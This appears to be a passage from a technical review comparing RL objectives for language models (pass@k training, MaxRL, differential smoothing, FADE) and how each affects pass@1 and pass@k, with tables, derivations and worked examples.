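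| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, puzzles | 10.9, 21.6 | 45.2, 56.0 | 44.5, 57.4 | 46.8, 57.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 1.1, 10.8 | 5.1, 10.9 | 5.0, 15.4 | 5.5, 14.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B, mathematics | 12.6, 35.1 | 21.2, 48.7 | 20.9, 52.9 | 24.2, 52.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B, mathematics | 24.6, 54.9 | 28.8, 57.6 | 29.0, 60.9 | 31.4, 58.6 |

Pass@k training beat ordinary RL on pass@k in every row, and its pass@1 was at most 0.7 points lower. A second stage of ordinary RL then raised pass@1 in every row but lost some of the pass@k gain on mathematics. The second stage also added more training, which may account for part of the pass@1 gain.

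The 7B model's large improvement on the puzzles came mostly from code-breaking, where pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary RL, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32B model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary RL alone, and the first stage added little to its results overall. Chen, Qin and colleagues report drawing eight samples per question on these tests, so the gains may not extend to hundreds of attempts.

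Giving wrong answers credit might have helped simply by adding noise. To check, the researchers ran ordinary RL but changed the reward to 1 for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers. Both scores got worse, and they dropped further as the noise increased.

### When optimising pass@k lowers pass@1

The gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point in the same direction on any single problem, so they can conflict only when averaged over several problems, as Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. For each problem, they consider how much a small step that improves performance on it would raise or lower average pass@1. The two gradients conflict when the average of these effects, weighted by k(1 − p)^(k−1), is negative, where p is the model's pass@1 on the problem.

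Suppose a step on a problem with p = 0.6 raises average pass@1 by 3 units, and a step on a problem with p = 0.05 lowers it by 0.5. With equal weights, the net effect is a gain of 2.5. With the pass@8 weights, the net effect is 0.013 × 3 − 5.6 × 0.5, a loss of about 2.8.

Barakat and colleagues found such a conflict in a distilled 8B Llama model, using MATH problems that the model solved either less than 10% or more than 85% of the time. Leaving out the problems in between makes a conflict easier to find, so their training experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8 in five separate runs, each on 2,000 MATH problems, and tested it on 500 others.

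| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The 95% intervals for both changes exclude zero. If ordinary RL would have raised pass@1 in the same setting, the loss in pass@1 from using the pass@8 objective instead is larger than the measured 2.4 points.

The five language models listed above, which Chen, Qin and colleagues trained on puzzles and mathematics, started below 25% and gained pass@1. Their sixth model, a ByteDance model that also handles images, averaged 62.9% over two tests before pass@k training and 63.0% after it. On one of the tests, its pass@1 fell from 54.6% to 53.9%. The starting level may explain the difference. A model that starts at 70% already solves many problems almost every time, and for a problem it solves 90% of the time (p =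 0.9), the pass@8 factor is less than one in a million. If training on hard problems damages performance on those easy ones, the objective does almost nothing to counter the damage.

Gai and colleagues tested pass@k training independently. On mathematics with Mistral's 8B model, it slightly improved pass@64 over GRPO but lowered pass@1. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, training collapsed at every k they tried, from 2 to 4. They suspect that the five answers they drew per Countdown problem were too few.

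### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes MaxRL, which favours hard problems without ignoring easy ones. It aims to maximise the average of log p, where p is the total probability the model gives to all correct answers to a problem. The gradient on one problem is ∇p/p. Cross-entropy in SFT also maximises a log-probability, but that of one written solution, whereas under MaxRL the model can raise p by making any correct solution more likely.

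The logarithm has the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Maximum likelihood improves pass@k at every k, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary RL uses only the k = 1 term of this objective. MaxRL includes the terms from k = 1 to T, so the MaxRL gradient is ∇p multiplied by (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

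The method requires only a small change to GRPO's code. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 15 and each wrong answer gets −1. With 16 answers per problem, T is 15, and drawing more answers adds more terms. In ordinary RL, extra answers only reduce the noise in the estimate of the same gradient.

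The next table gives the factor in front of ∇p under each objective.

| p | Ordinary RL | GRPO, large groups | Pass@8 | MaxRL, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.013 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | almost 0 | 1.05 |

MaxRL's factor never falls below 1, so easy problems keep at least the weight they have in ordinary RL. MaxRL should therefore be less likely to lower pass@1 than training on pass@8, although interference between problems could still lower it. GRPO's factor rises again on very easy problems, and Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to GRPO's losses in pass@k.

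They trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, while GRPO lost pass@k at large k.

The reported efficiency gain of up to 20 times is how many times fewer samples the MaxRL model needs to match the GRPO model's pass@k, when a perfect verifier picks out the correct answer. The measured range was 2.3 to 19.2 times. These ratios can look large because pass@k rises slowly at large k. If each doubling of the samples adds two points, a lead of eight points is equivalent to 16 times fewer samples. The gain does not measure training speed or accuracy on a single attempt, and it disappears if the answers can't be checked.

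In a second experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small model, on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO's pass@1 peaked after about 10 epochs, and its pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook GRPO on pass@1 at around 30 epochs, and kept pass@k above the starting level for much of the run. Repeated training on the same problems can therefore lower pass@k under RL as well as SFT, and how much depends on the objective.

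### Differential smoothing

Pass@k training and MaxRL change how much each problem counts, but they reward all correct solutions to a problem equally. Differential smoothing, the method by Gai and colleagues, gives more reward to the less probable ones, to counter RL's tendency to concentrate on a few solutions. In its theoretical form, a correct solution y earns

1 − γ log π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and γ sets the size of the bonus. Wrong answers earn 0, as usual.

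An older remedy, the entropy bonus, rewards improbable answers whether or not they are correct. There are usually many improbable wrong answers, and together they can absorb a lot of probability. The earlier example of the KL-regularised optimum had two correct solutions with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among 60 wrong answers, and γ is half of β. The bonus then replaces π₀(y) with its square root in the formula for the optimum.

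| Bonus | First correct solution | Second correct solution | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| For every answer | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| For correct answers only | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Both bonuses make the first solution 1.7 times as likely as the second, down from 3 times, but the bonus for every answer lowers pass@1 from 0.87 to 0.59, while the restricted bonus raises it to 0.94. Gai and colleagues prove more generally that, within the same limit on distance from the starting model, the restricted bonus can produce as much variety among correct solutions as an entropy bonus, with at least as high a success rate.

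DS-GRPO, the final method tested, also adjusts the advantage of wrong answers, in the opposite direction. It adds −γ log π(y) to the advantage of a correct answer and subtracts a similar term from that of a wrong one, where π(y) is the answer's probability under a recent version of the model. Improbable wrong answers therefore get the largest penalties. In ablations, the change to correct answers helped mainly at large k, the change to wrong answers helped at every k, and using both gave the best results.

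On Countdown, DS-GRPO raised the pass@k of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by about four points over GRPO at every k tested. On five mathematics benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points in pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points in pass@64. The 6.7-point gain, on AIME 2024, amounts to about two of the 30 problems.

Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the starting model at up to 8,192 attempts. GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the starting model at one attempt but 3.8 points behind at 8,192, while DS-GRPO was 12.7 points ahead at one and 1.6 points ahead at 8,192. Between 16 and 128 attempts, however, GRPO matched DS-GRPO or beat it by up to half a point.

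An ordinary entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0 points on logic puzzles and by 6.0 points on mathematics, but raised it by 3.4 points on Countdown. By a language model's rough estimate, there were 1.5 ways to solve each logic puzzle and 16 ways to solve each Countdown puzzle.

### Runs that started from SFT models

An experiment can show that an objective repairs the SFT trade-off only if it starts from a model that SFT has already narrowed. The main tests of MaxRL on mathematics started from base models. The differential smoothing experiments started from both base and instruction-tuned models, with no controlled SFT stage before RL. Barakat and colleagues also started from a finished instruction-tuned model.

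Among the pass@k training runs, those on DeepSeek's distilled models are the clearest cases of RL after SFT. For the 1.5B model, ordinary RL raised pass@k by 13.6 points, and pass@k training added another 4.2. The 13.6-point gain may be inflated, because training capped answers at 10,240 tokens, and Yang found that a tight cap penalises this starting model more than its RL versions. The 4.2-point difference is less affected because it compares two trained models. It is also unclear whether SFT had lowered pass@k at all, since Kim and colleagues found that this distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base model.

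Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many RL weightings from common SFT checkpoints. One was a Qwen2.5 7B model that they had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other was a 32B Meta model for code. RL used 25,000 competitive programming problems. To vary the emphasis on hard problems, they made the strength of the update proportional to

p(1 − p)^α

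which peaks at p = 1/(1 + α). Ordinary RL corresponds to α = 1, with its peak at 0.5, and α = 2 moves the peak to 0.33. On the 7B model, α = 2 raised pass@k by about 5% over GRPO. The 32B model did better with the emphasis on medium problems.

Weightings based on pass@k gave the highest final pass@100 on programming and mathematics at both sizes. But focusing on hard problems makes each update noisier, because fewer problems contribute to it and few of the sampled answers are correct. Hard but solvable problems also become scarcer as the model improves.

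Decugis and colleagues therefore propose a schedule, FADE, that starts with a strong focus on hard problems and relaxes it as the success rate rises. When the model's entropy falls below a target, FADE also penalises wrong answers more heavily. Applying the heavier penalty from the start sped up early learning but eventually lowered pass@100. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FADE beat GRPO and the best fixed weightings at every k shown. It also reached its best pass@1 sooner than the best fixed weighting, by 20,000 training steps on the 7B model and 2,000 on the 32B model.

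These runs show that the choice of objective still matters after SFT. Because all runs of a given size started from the same SFT checkpoint, they can't show whether any objective recovers the pass@k that a longer SFT run would lose. A direct test would be to train Havrilla's two-epoch and four-epoch models with each objective and compare the results with both starting points.
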